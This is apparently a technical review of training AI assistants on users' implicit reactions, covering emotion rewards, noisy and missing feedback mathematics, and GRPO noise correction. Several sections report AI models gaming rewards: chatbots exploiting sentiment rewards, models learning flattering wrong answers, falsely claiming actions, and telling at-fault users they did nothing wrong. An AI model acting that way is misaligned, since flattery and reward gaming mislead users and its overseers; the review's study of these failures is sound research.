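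Zhou and colleagues don't define accuracy for this task, so it is hard to tell how good 70% is. If accuracy is the share of emails with all six decisions right, the models improved a great deal, since coin flips would score only 1.6%. If it is the share of individual decisions that are right, coin flips would already score 50%. The researchers also don't explain how one reaction affects six models. If all six receive the same reward, one wrong decision lowers the probability of the five right ones too.

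According to the abstract, reinforcement learning improved the pre-trained models by "up to 43%". This most likely means a relative gain on the three-intent task, which would raise accuracy from 63% to about 90%. It can't mean percentage points on that task, because a model that starts at 63% can gain at most 37. It could also mean 43% fewer errors, which would raise accuracy to about 79%, or a gain of 43 points on the six-action task, for which Zhou and colleagues don't give the pre-trained models' starting accuracy in the text. They report the results as learning curves, without a table or error bars, so readers can't easily check which meaning is right or how much the results varied between runs.

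### How robust the method is

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to partial and noisy feedback. Their evidence is strongest for partial feedback. Reducing coverage, the share of emails that get a reaction, from 100% to 15% lowered final accuracy only slightly, although the assistant needs many more emails to collect the same number of reactions. Coverage of 15% is also plausible for verdicts in users' replies to a coding assistant like the Qwen Team's, but it is far too high for heart reactions to a chatbot's messages.

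For wrong reactions, "robust" means that the models still improved, although the errors lowered their score on the harder task by nearly 10 points. This is expected if the errors are random, because most of them cancel against correct reactions and leave a weaker update that still points the right way on average. In NARLE's favour, the error rate in the test was about seven times the emotion classifier's measured error rate, so the classifier could do much worse on real replies and still stay within the range tested.

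The more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they generated the reactions during training. They write that customers are "assumed" to leave feedback. They needed emails with known correct intents to plot accuracy, so the simplest procedure would have been to compare the sampled intent with the correct one, generate a positive or negative reaction accordingly, delete 85% of the reactions, and corrupt a third of the rest. It is unclear whether the emotion classifier then had to read those reactions as text or whether the rewards went straight into the update. If they went straight into the update, the learning curves would test REINFORCE on degraded labels and provide no evidence about emotion. It is also unclear whether a "wrong" reaction was always the opposite of the right one or could be neutral, which would do less damage.

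Nothing in the paper suggests that missing or wrong feedback depended on what the assistant did. In a real inbox it surely would, because users are more likely to write back about a cancelled meeting than a moved one. When the assistant classifies an email as "other", it takes no action, so the user may have nothing to react to. If the classification was a mistake, the user might find out only on arriving at an empty meeting room. The assistant would therefore get most of its feedback on some actions and hardly any on others, and the 15% condition doesn't test this.

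The small number of actions also made the problem easier. When a user complains about one of three intents, only two candidates remain, but a chatbot could have written any number of other replies. A classifier can also please users only by choosing the right action, so Zhou and colleagues could treat a pleased user and a correct intent as nearly the same thing. That isn't safe when the policy writes its own text, because it could also please users by apologising well or by falsely claiming to have moved a meeting that it cancelled.

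### Emotion rewards for systems that write text

Zhou and colleagues used private customer emails, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, and no one seems to have published a replication. But the idea of using emotion as a reward is older than NARLE, and other researchers have since extended it.

Most task-oriented dialogue systems, such as hotel-booking assistants, used to learn from a single reward for success or failure at the end of the conversation. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) proposed adding the user's sentiment as an immediate reward, so that the system also gets feedback during the conversation. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained open-ended chatbots on signals such as sentiment and laughter in people's messages. These chatbots all became more cheerful and supportive. Some versions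 trained without a penalty for drifting from the original language model also learned to exploit simple rewards, for example by asking questions at the expense of realistic language. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), users' laughter and sentiment correlated with their upvotes and downvotes, which suggests that such signals carry some information about satisfaction.

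The closest successor to NARLE is LUSTER, a booking system that Feng, Lin and colleagues presented in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025). It converts emotion to the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1, but it writes its own replies. It builds on *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024), in which the same group used emotion both as a reward and as information for choosing the next action. During training, LUSTER drafts several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. The software subtracts the drafts' average reward from each draft's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. A neutral reaction therefore counts against a reply if the other drafts pleased the user. These comparisons require a simulation because a real user reacts only to the one reply they receive.

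Feng and colleagues tested several versions of LUSTER in simulated conversations. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion on the scale from −1 to +1. Content errors are facts that the system was supposed to convey but left out, or that it made up.

| Version | Task success | User sentiment | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human operators | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Same, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
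| Then sentiment reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Then success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

When sentiment was the only reward, the simulated users became happier but completed fewer of their tasks. But when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different language model, the sentiment reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. They suspect that different models exploit the sentiment reward in different ways. For each model, the version trained with both rewards had the highest task success of the five.

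Feng and colleagues also recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do assigned tasks with the finished systems. People reported success in 90.9% of conversations with the version trained on both rewards, and in 87.8% with the version trained only by imitation and without emotion labels. With about 100 ratings per system, the standard error of that difference is roughly 4 points, so it could easily be chance. But the version trained on both rewards asked for clarification more often, in 72.7% of conversations compared with 53.1%, and ended warmly about twice as often. The participants only evaluated the systems, so the study doesn't show whether their emotions would have been a good reward for training.

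### RLVER and simulated feelings

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a chatbot to support upset people, using the user's simulated emotion as the only reward. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed backstory and a hidden wish, such as wanting advice or wanting someone to listen. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

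This design avoids two of the problems that Zhou and colleagues tried to test. Every conversation gets a reward, and no classifier has to infer the user's emotion because the simulator outputs it as a number. Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives them through explicit reasoning from the user's character, goals and conversation. This reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would have felt the same way.

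The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its score on a standard mathematics test fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. These results are for the best of four versions, which was trained with PPO and had to write out its thoughts before each reply. The PPO version without that step had an average emotion score of 61.7.

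The same simulator provided both the training rewards and these test scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user, who reveals less and is harder to please. The best model scored 59.6 with this user, compared with 79.2 with the original. Models trained with the stricter user did worse, and the one without the written thoughts scored only 19.8 on the original test. The researchers think a reserved user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to discover what works. If they are right, a developer whose real users seldom show pleasure would have the same problem.

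Others have since tried to make emotional rewards harder to exploit. In *Echo-N1* (2025), training an empathetic chatbot against a reward model that outputs a single number led to severe reward hacking, where the chatbot raised its score in ways that didn't serve the reward's purpose. Yes-or-no rewards and comparisons with a reference answer were less prone to this. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate rewards for a simulated user's emotional and cognitive needs and adjusts their balance as those needs change.

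### When some users want to hear they did nothing wrong

RLVER's simulated users want different things, and the chatbot can't see what they want. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, users want the chatbot to agree that they are not at fault, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. Together these make up 24.6% of the scenarios. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the same share for users who privately want validation. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with different shares of such users, from none to half, to see what the model would learn from them.

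They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised the figure by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

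The trained models also sided more often with posters who were not at fault, so they could still tell the two groups apart but had become more willing to side with everyone. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this tendency. On average, models trained with RLVER's own mix or with half validation-seekers sided with at-fault posters 13 points more often than the original model did. When the poster had asked to be told if they were wrong, the increase was still 11 points.

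To test whether the result depended on the simulator's emotion scores, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. They didn't give the rater the emotion score or the user's private wish, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with half validation-seekers and training with none was still 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rater's input included the users' replies, and pleased replies presumably raised its ratings. A developer who infers satisfaction from real users' messages would have much the same problem.

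When the chatbot was given each user's wish during training, it instead learned to side with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with other at-fault posters less often than before. So it could learn to treat users differently, but its replies were still no better than the original model's at reflecting whether a poster was at fault.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had already released. One of the RLVER models sided 3 to 6 points more often than the model it was built from with at-fault posters who asked for honesty, and five of the six usable models showed an increase. The released models differ from their originals in several ways, so the controlled retraining is better evidence of the cause. But the retraining mostly used one small model, with simulated users from a single model family, and the size of the effect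 varied considerably between runs.

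## What wrong reactions do to the update

Zhou and colleagues' email assistant kept improving even when a third of the reactions were wrong. The policy-gradient equation predicts this for random errors. It also shows that errors do far more damage if they favour some responses over others.

Suppose each outcome has a true reward r*, which is 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is bad. The developer observes only a recorded reward r, which is also 1 or 0. The false-positive rate, ρ+, is the probability that r = 1 after a bad outcome. The false-negative rate, ρ−, is the probability that r = 0 after a good one. If the assistant cancels a meeting instead of moving it, and the user thanks it for moving the meeting, the result is a false positive. If the assistant moves the meeting correctly but the software fails to detect the user's thanks, the result is a false negative. The update is the same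 whether the user or the software made the mistake.

The average recorded reward is ρ+ after a bad outcome and 1 − ρ− after a good one. One formula covers both:

E[ r | r* ] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × r*

Now suppose that the two rates are the same for every response to a given prompt. Putting the recorded reward into the policy gradient gives

E[ r × ∇ log π ] = ρ+ × E[ ∇ log π ] + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × E[ r* × ∇ log π ].

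The first term is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline does not bias the update. The remaining term is the correct update multiplied by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. This factor, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, shrinks the update without changing its direction.

The same factor applies to rewards of +1 and −1. If a third of them have the wrong sign, a good outcome receives an average reward of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 and a bad one receives −1/3, which is a third of the correct size in each case. In the scheduling example, with both actions at 50% and a step size of 0.1, a correct reaction lowers the score for cancelling by 0.05. With a third of reactions reversed, the average drop is about 0.017, because one update in three goes the wrong way. After 32 reactions, correct updates will outnumber wrong ones by about 10.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so the policy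 has very probably moved in the right direction.

J can be tiny even when most recorded rewards are right. Suppose polite users thank the assistant after 95% of good outcomes and 90% of bad ones, and the developer records thanks as approval and anything else as disapproval. If nine outcomes in ten are good, 86.5% of the recorded rewards are correct. But J is only 0.05, so the assistant learns from a signal a twentieth of the size it would be if every reward were correct.

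### When the signal reaches zero

If ρ+ + ρ− = 1, good and bad outcomes get the same average reward. The expected update is then zero, and the policy drifts at random. If the sum is greater than 1, the update points the wrong way and training makes the assistant worse.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs while randomly reversing some of the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their mathematical model predicts that, as long as J is positive, noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones but take more training steps, about twice as many at J = 0.5.

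Developers rarely train for long enough to reach that point. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, including this one. They report that at J = 0.3 the Python model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. J also doesn't predict how much errors will harm a particular model. In another experiment they review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

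### A flattering wrong answer

The derivation assumed that the error rates are the same for all responses to a prompt. Suppose instead that the assistant can give either a correct but blunt answer, which the developer records as good 60% of the time, or a wrong but flattering one, which the developer records as good 70% of the time. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, the average update raises the score of the wrong answer until the policy almost always gives it.

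More data doesn't help. After 100 reactions to each answer, the correct one still has about a 7% chance of having the better record. After 10,000 reactions to each, that chance is practically zero, because the extra data removes the random error, which was the only thing that could have put the correct answer ahead.

Average error rates can hide this problem. Suppose the developer records four kinds of answer as good at these rates:

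| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 90% | 70% |
| Blunt | 60% | 20% |

If the four kinds of answer are equally common, ρ+ is 45%, ρ− is 25% and J is 0.30, which looks good enough to learn from. Training favours answers that are both correct and flattering when the assistant can give them. But some correct answers can't be flattering, such as telling someone that they caused an argument, and in those cases training favours a flattering wrong answer. The rates also change during training, and ρ+ rises to 70% once all the answers are flattering.

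How much harm errors do therefore depends on what they vary with:

| The error rate depends on | Example | Effect on the average update | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the outcome was good | Software misreads a random tenth of replies | Smaller, in the right direction | Helps |
| The user or prompt | Some users thank the assistant for everything | Usually right for each prompt, but some prompts count for less | Helps where J is positive |
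| The response | Users reward flattery | Can favour the wrong response | Can make the mistake more certain |

In the middle case, ρ+ and J differ between prompts. The constant ρ+ still drops out, just as a baseline may depend on the prompt, but J acts as a weight on each prompt. If J is 0.8 for requests from outspoken users and 0.2 for requests from reserved ones, the outspoken users' requests count four times as much. A model with limited capacity will tend to serve the people whose reactions are easiest to read. If J is negative for some prompts, perhaps because they come from sarcastic users whom the software takes literally, training makes the assistant worse on those prompts.

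### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on the response. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately built faults into the program that graded the answers. With correct grading, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% mostly just slowed learning.

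Other faults did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for correct grading. The model that opened with "Certainly" still mostly did the sum correctly, but the one rewarded for "python" started writing code and making up its output. The result depended mainly on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to occur with right answers.

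The grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. A grader that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer led to a plateau. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. False negatives did less harm. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

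Flattery probably resembles "Certainly" when an answer can be both flattering and right, and "python" when it can't. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. This evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

### Correcting for known error rates

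If the error rates are known and don't depend on the response, a developer can undo the errors' average effect. The idea comes from classification. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels, with a different flip probability for each class. They showed how to adjust the training loss so that its average over the noise equals the loss with correct labels. On one synthetic dataset, they achieved over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

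Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, apply the same idea to rewards. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that each true reward is recorded as each possible value. They then use the matrix to replace the recorded rewards with corrected ones. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and a third of them are reversed, the corrected rewards are +3 and −3. A good outcome then earns an average of 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1, its true reward.

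The correction restores the average but increases the variance, in this example ninefold, from 8/9 to 8. For a related algorithm that estimates the value of each action, Wang, Liu and Li prove that when there are two reward levels, the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor proportional to 1/J². With a third of rewards reversed, 1/J² is 9. As J approaches zero, the variance grows without limit.

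They also tested the method on five Atari games with PPO, estimating the error rates during training. Average scores improved by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. The gains varied by game. At 30% noise, the score in one game more than quadrupled, while in another it fell by about a third. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion-matrix model to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy is best. Such errors can occur with only three reward levels. For example, if software reads 60% of complaints as praise, complaints receive an average reward of +0.2, which is more than a neutral reply receives.

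### GRPO with noisy rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that many developers use to train language models on mathematics and code. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a grader rewards each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, much as LUSTER did with its drafts. If one of four responses is correct, its adjusted reward is about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. Both versions can include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

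El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied how wrong rewards affect these methods, assuming that the errors may depend on the prompt but not on the response. They prove that training still improves on the starting model if J is positive, but that with a fixed penalty it settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards.

Wrong reactions weaken the reward but not the penalty. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and β = 0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). With clean rewards (J = 1), the odds rise from 1 to 7.4, so the model is right 88% of the time. With J = 1/3, they rise only to 1.9, or 66%. Longer training doesn't close this gap. Rad and colleagues' prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning applies when there is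 no penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues correct each recorded reward by subtracting ρ+ and dividing the result by J. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average already removes ρ+, so the correction amounts to dividing by J. A developer could get the same effect by multiplying the penalty weight by J and dividing the step size by J. The correction therefore can't reverse a preference for flattering wrong answers.

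GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any rescaling of them. The full method therefore also estimates what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

The researchers first tested the correction by flipping correct rewards at known rates. At ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.4, a small Qwen model scored 62.2% on school mathematics problems without the correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. They then used existing reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate. These are the results for Dr. GRPO:

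| Task and reward model | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-based | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Maths, AceMath | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, Mistral-based | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
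| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. All these rewards came from answer checks and reward models, not from users' reactions.

Two details suggest caution. AceMath has the higher J of the two mathematics reward models, yet both language models did worse with it before correction. If errors depended only on whether the answer was right, the language models should have done better with AceMath, so the errors may well depend on other things about the response too. Chance also seems to affect the results a lot. In a test with GRPO, the researchers corrected the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation, which by their own argument should change nothing. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Gains of two or three points may therefore be mostly luck, although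 every comparison in the table favours the correction.

Other work has found that such corrections fail when the errors have a pattern. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and a similar correction didn't help even when it used the true error rates.

### Simulated raters and real ones

Machine translation research offers a closer comparison to user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained translation systems on one simulated rating per translation. The rating started as a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They then made it less reliable, to imitate human raters, by rounding it to a few levels, adding random variation, and making it consistently harsh or generous.

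Random variation in the ratings hurt training the most. To set a realistic level of variation, the researchers measured how much people's ratings of the same translation differed across 7,200 translations. At that level, the systems gained about 30% less from training than with exact scores. Ratings of only 0 or 1 still improved the systems by at least one point. Harsh or generous ratings had little effect except at the harshest setting, where the gain for Chinese fell by 35%.

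These errors were fairly benign. A harsh rater gave lower scores but still ranked translations in the right order, and the random variation in ratings depended only on a translation's true score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real variation probably depends on the text too. None of their raters preferred a fluent mistranslation to a clumsy but accurate one.

Real ratings proved harder to learn from. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an online shop that collected 148,000 star ratings from users for about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on them gave disappointing results, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. The paper reports a follow-up study of how consistently people judge translations, in which 16 people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14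 people compared translations in pairs. All of these ratings were explicit. Implicit reactions have to be interpreted by software, which adds its own mistakes to those of the users.

### Estimating flip rates for users' reactions

To estimate ρ+ and ρ−, a developer needs some interactions whose true outcome is known. For the scheduling assistant, an auditor could compare the user's request with the calendar, then check what reward the system recorded. The auditor could then estimate ρ+ from the bad outcomes and ρ− from the good ones.

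El Mansouri and colleagues show how large the sample must be. To estimate J to within a relative error δ, with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

m = 2 × ln(4/η) / (δ² × J²)

good outcomes and as many bad ones. If J is 1/3, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence requires about 7,900 of each. The formula is cautious, and a standard normal approximation gives about 1,500 when both error rates are a third. If only one outcome in ten is bad, the auditor would still have to check about 15,000 interactions to find enough bad ones. For the very polite users with J = 0.05, the same approximation gives about 21,000 outcomes of each kind.

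El Mansouri and colleagues created bad outcomes instead of searching for them. They set aside 20% of their data and spoiled half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. A company can't reasonably mishandle thousands of customers' meetings on purpose to see which customers complain. It could pay testers, but they may react differently from customers with real meetings at stake. Artificial mistakes may also be easier to spot than the ones the assistant makes. Auditors also have to read the interactions, which removes the privacy advantage of learning from reactions.

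Methods that need fewer resources compare reactions with one another. Wang, Liu and Li's algorithm collects repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and treats the most common one as the true reward. This requires the true reward to be fixed and the situation to recur, but conversations rarely repeat exactly. The algorithm also can't correct an error that most users share. If 70% of reactions to the flattering wrong answer are positive, it will treat the answer as good and the other 30% of reactions as errors.

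Estimating the error rate from how often users agree has the same weakness. If two users react to the same outcome and each is independently wrong a third of the time, they will agree 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, and a developer can calculate the error rate from that figure. But if the same flattery fools both users, they will agree more often, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

A developer who suspects flattery could estimate separate rates for each type of response. In the four-way example above, ρ+ and ρ− are 0.7 and 0.1 for flattering answers, and 0.2 and 0.4 for blunt ones. With these rates, the corrected reward averages (0.7 − 0.7) / 0.2 = 0 for the flattering wrong answer and (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1 for the blunt correct one. With the pooled rates, the averages would be 0.83 and 0.5, still in the wrong order. But the developer has to audit each type separately and think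 of flattery in advance.

The audit also needs repeating as the assistant changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.

Developers can also train on the audited outcomes directly. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar approach by switching between their faulty grader and a correct one. When they used the correct grader on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the behaviour that the faulty grader wrongly rewarded.

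## What missing reactions do to the update

Most users leave no reaction, so most interactions give the developer no reward to train on. How much this matters depends on why the reactions are missing. Let o be 1 if the developer observes a reaction to a response and 0 otherwise. The coverage, c, is the probability that o is 1. If the developer skips silent interactions, or gives them a reward of 0, each interaction contributes o × r × ∇ log π to the update.

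In the simplest case, c is the same for every user, request and response. The average update is then

E[ o × r × ∇ log π ] = c × E[ r × ∇ log π ].

The update is smaller than with full coverage but points the same way, which fits the email assistant's good results at 15% coverage. A larger step size can restore the update's size, but it also enlarges the random errors. The main drawback of low coverage is that the developer needs more interactions.

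To estimate how many more, suppose rewards are +1 or −1 and a share f of them have the wrong sign. Take a single parameter, and write g for its part of ∇ log π and G for the average of g times the true reward, which is the correct update. The average contribution of one interaction is c × (1 − 2f) × G. The square of the contribution is g² if there is a reaction and 0 if there isn't, so it averages c × E[g²]. Dividing the squared average by this measure of noise gives

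c × (1 − 2f)² × G² / E[g²].

The last part, G² / E[g²], doesn't depend on how users react. Since the ratio grows in proportion to the number of interactions, the number needed for a given reliability is proportional to 1 / (c × (1 − 2f)²). With 15% coverage and no errors, the developer needs about 7 times as many interactions as with full coverage. If a third of the reactions are also reversed, the developer needs 60 times as many. With 0.1% coverage, which is about the level for heart emojis, the developer would need 1,000 times as many even without errors.

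These figures are approximate. They use the mean square in place of the variance, which is reasonable when a single interaction gives little information about which way the parameter should move. That is usually true of a large model that handles many kinds of request, but not of the two-action scheduling example, where every correct reaction changes the scores by the same amount. The calculation also assumes that reactions are independent and that the policy barely changes while the developer collects them.

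By this measure, a wrong reaction slows learning much more than a missing one. Halving the coverage doubles the number of interactions needed, while reversing a third of the reactions multiplies it by nine. Discarding reactions that are hard to interpret can therefore speed up learning. Suppose software finds a verdict in 20% of replies and gets a quarter of those verdicts wrong, so that c × (1 − 2f)² is 0.05. If only 10% of the half it is most confident about are wrong, keeping just that half raises the figure to 0.064.

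The third version of Kongsilp's reader made a trade of this kind. It first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict, and ignores silence, hedging and thanks for trying. On a set of recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

Kongsilp tried both versions in a simulated online shop, with the same nightly training as in the customer-service simulation. Three of the five models that used the second version stopped completing purchases after the first night. With the third version, four of five scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 of models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though most of the attempts they learned from were still real successes. These models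 learned mainly by imitation, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result suggests that a model that keeps training on very few examples may lose what it had learned rather than just learn slowly.

### Who leaves feedback on AI assistants

Coverage is rarely constant in practice. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. A language model classified the sentiment of their messages and found approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns.

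*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a hospital in Brussels. During a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of the 815 responses they could have rated. They left no ratings for drafting notes, which made up 15% of conversations. When the hospital opened the assistant to all its clinicians, more than a thousand people used it, but the amount of feedback fell. The share of responses rated in a pilot with keen volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to the share rated in routine use.

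*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports monthly figures for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in late 2024. About three-quarters were positive. The paper warns that the users who leave ratings are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. The table shows these figures beside the verdicts that the Qwen Team found in engineers' replies to a coding assistant.

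| Assistant and signal | Share of turns with a reaction | Share of reactions that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant, thumbs | 0.6% | Not reported |
| Google's coding assistant, sentiment of messages | About 8% | About 1 in 8 |
| Qwen Team's coding conversations, verdicts in replies | About 23% | About 1 in 7 |
| Hospital assistant, thumbs | 5.8% | 53% |
| Claude, thumbs | Not reported | 73–76% |

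Written replies to coding assistants are mostly negative, probably because a programmer has to complain to get a mistake fixed but has no need to praise working code. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more balanced or mostly positive. The mix of praise and complaint seems to depend heavily on how people can react, so it is a poor measure of overall satisfaction. The meaning of silence also varies. A neutral next message to a coding assistant is weak evidence that the last reply was good, since an unhappy programmer would often have complained.

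Little is known about which people leave feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had already given feedback. Daily users were more likely to leave thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. Just over half of those who left thumbs ratings said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. If that is even roughly accurate and these ratings are as rare on ChatGPT as on Google's assistant, a small group of enthusiasts supplies most of them.

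The interface also affects who stays silent. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always collected negative feedback but collected positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products let people give feedback on the website but not on a phone. Frik and colleagues also watched 13 eBay users try a feedback tool. Some of those who had to report a harmful response skipped the thumbs at first because they thought the thumbs were just for voting, and they looked for a more serious way to complain. Thumbs ratings may therefore miss some of the most important failures.

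### Users who react more count for more

If coverage depends on the user or the request but not on the response, the update is still right for each request. Coverage acts as a weight, as differences in the flip rate did, and the two weights multiply. Suppose all users send the same number of requests, but 10% of users react to 30% of responses and the rest react to 2%. In every 1,000 interactions, the first group supplies an average of 30 reactions and the second supplies 18, so more than 60% of the training signal comes from 10% of users.

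This does little harm if everyone wants the same thing, or if the model can tell from a request what kind of user it has. It matters when the model has to compromise. If talkative users like long explanations and quiet ones prefer short answers, a model that can't distinguish them will learn to give long explanations to both. Hospital staff who drafted notes had even less influence on the physicians' ratings, because none of them rated the results.

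### Responses that attract reactions

The update can change direction when some responses to a request draw more reactions than others. Suppose answer A settles a question, so most users read it and leave. Answer B is less useful but ends by asking how their day is going, so more of them write back. Of the users who react, 80% are pleased with A and 60% with B. With rewards of +1 and −1, their average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for B. But only 5% of users react to A, while 30% react to B.

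If silence counts as 0, the average reward is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for A and 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. REINFORCE increases the average of coverage times reward, so it shifts probability towards B. When each answer has a 50% probability and the step size is 0.1, the score for A falls by an average of 0.00075 per interaction and the score for B rises by the same amount. Over enough interactions, the policy will slowly settle on B.

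Now suppose the developer drops the silent interactions and subtracts the average observed reward from the rest. When the policy gives both answers equally often, that average is (0.03 + 0.06) / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.257. The average contributions become

- A: 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.257) = +0.017
- B: 0.30 × (0.2 − 0.257) = −0.017

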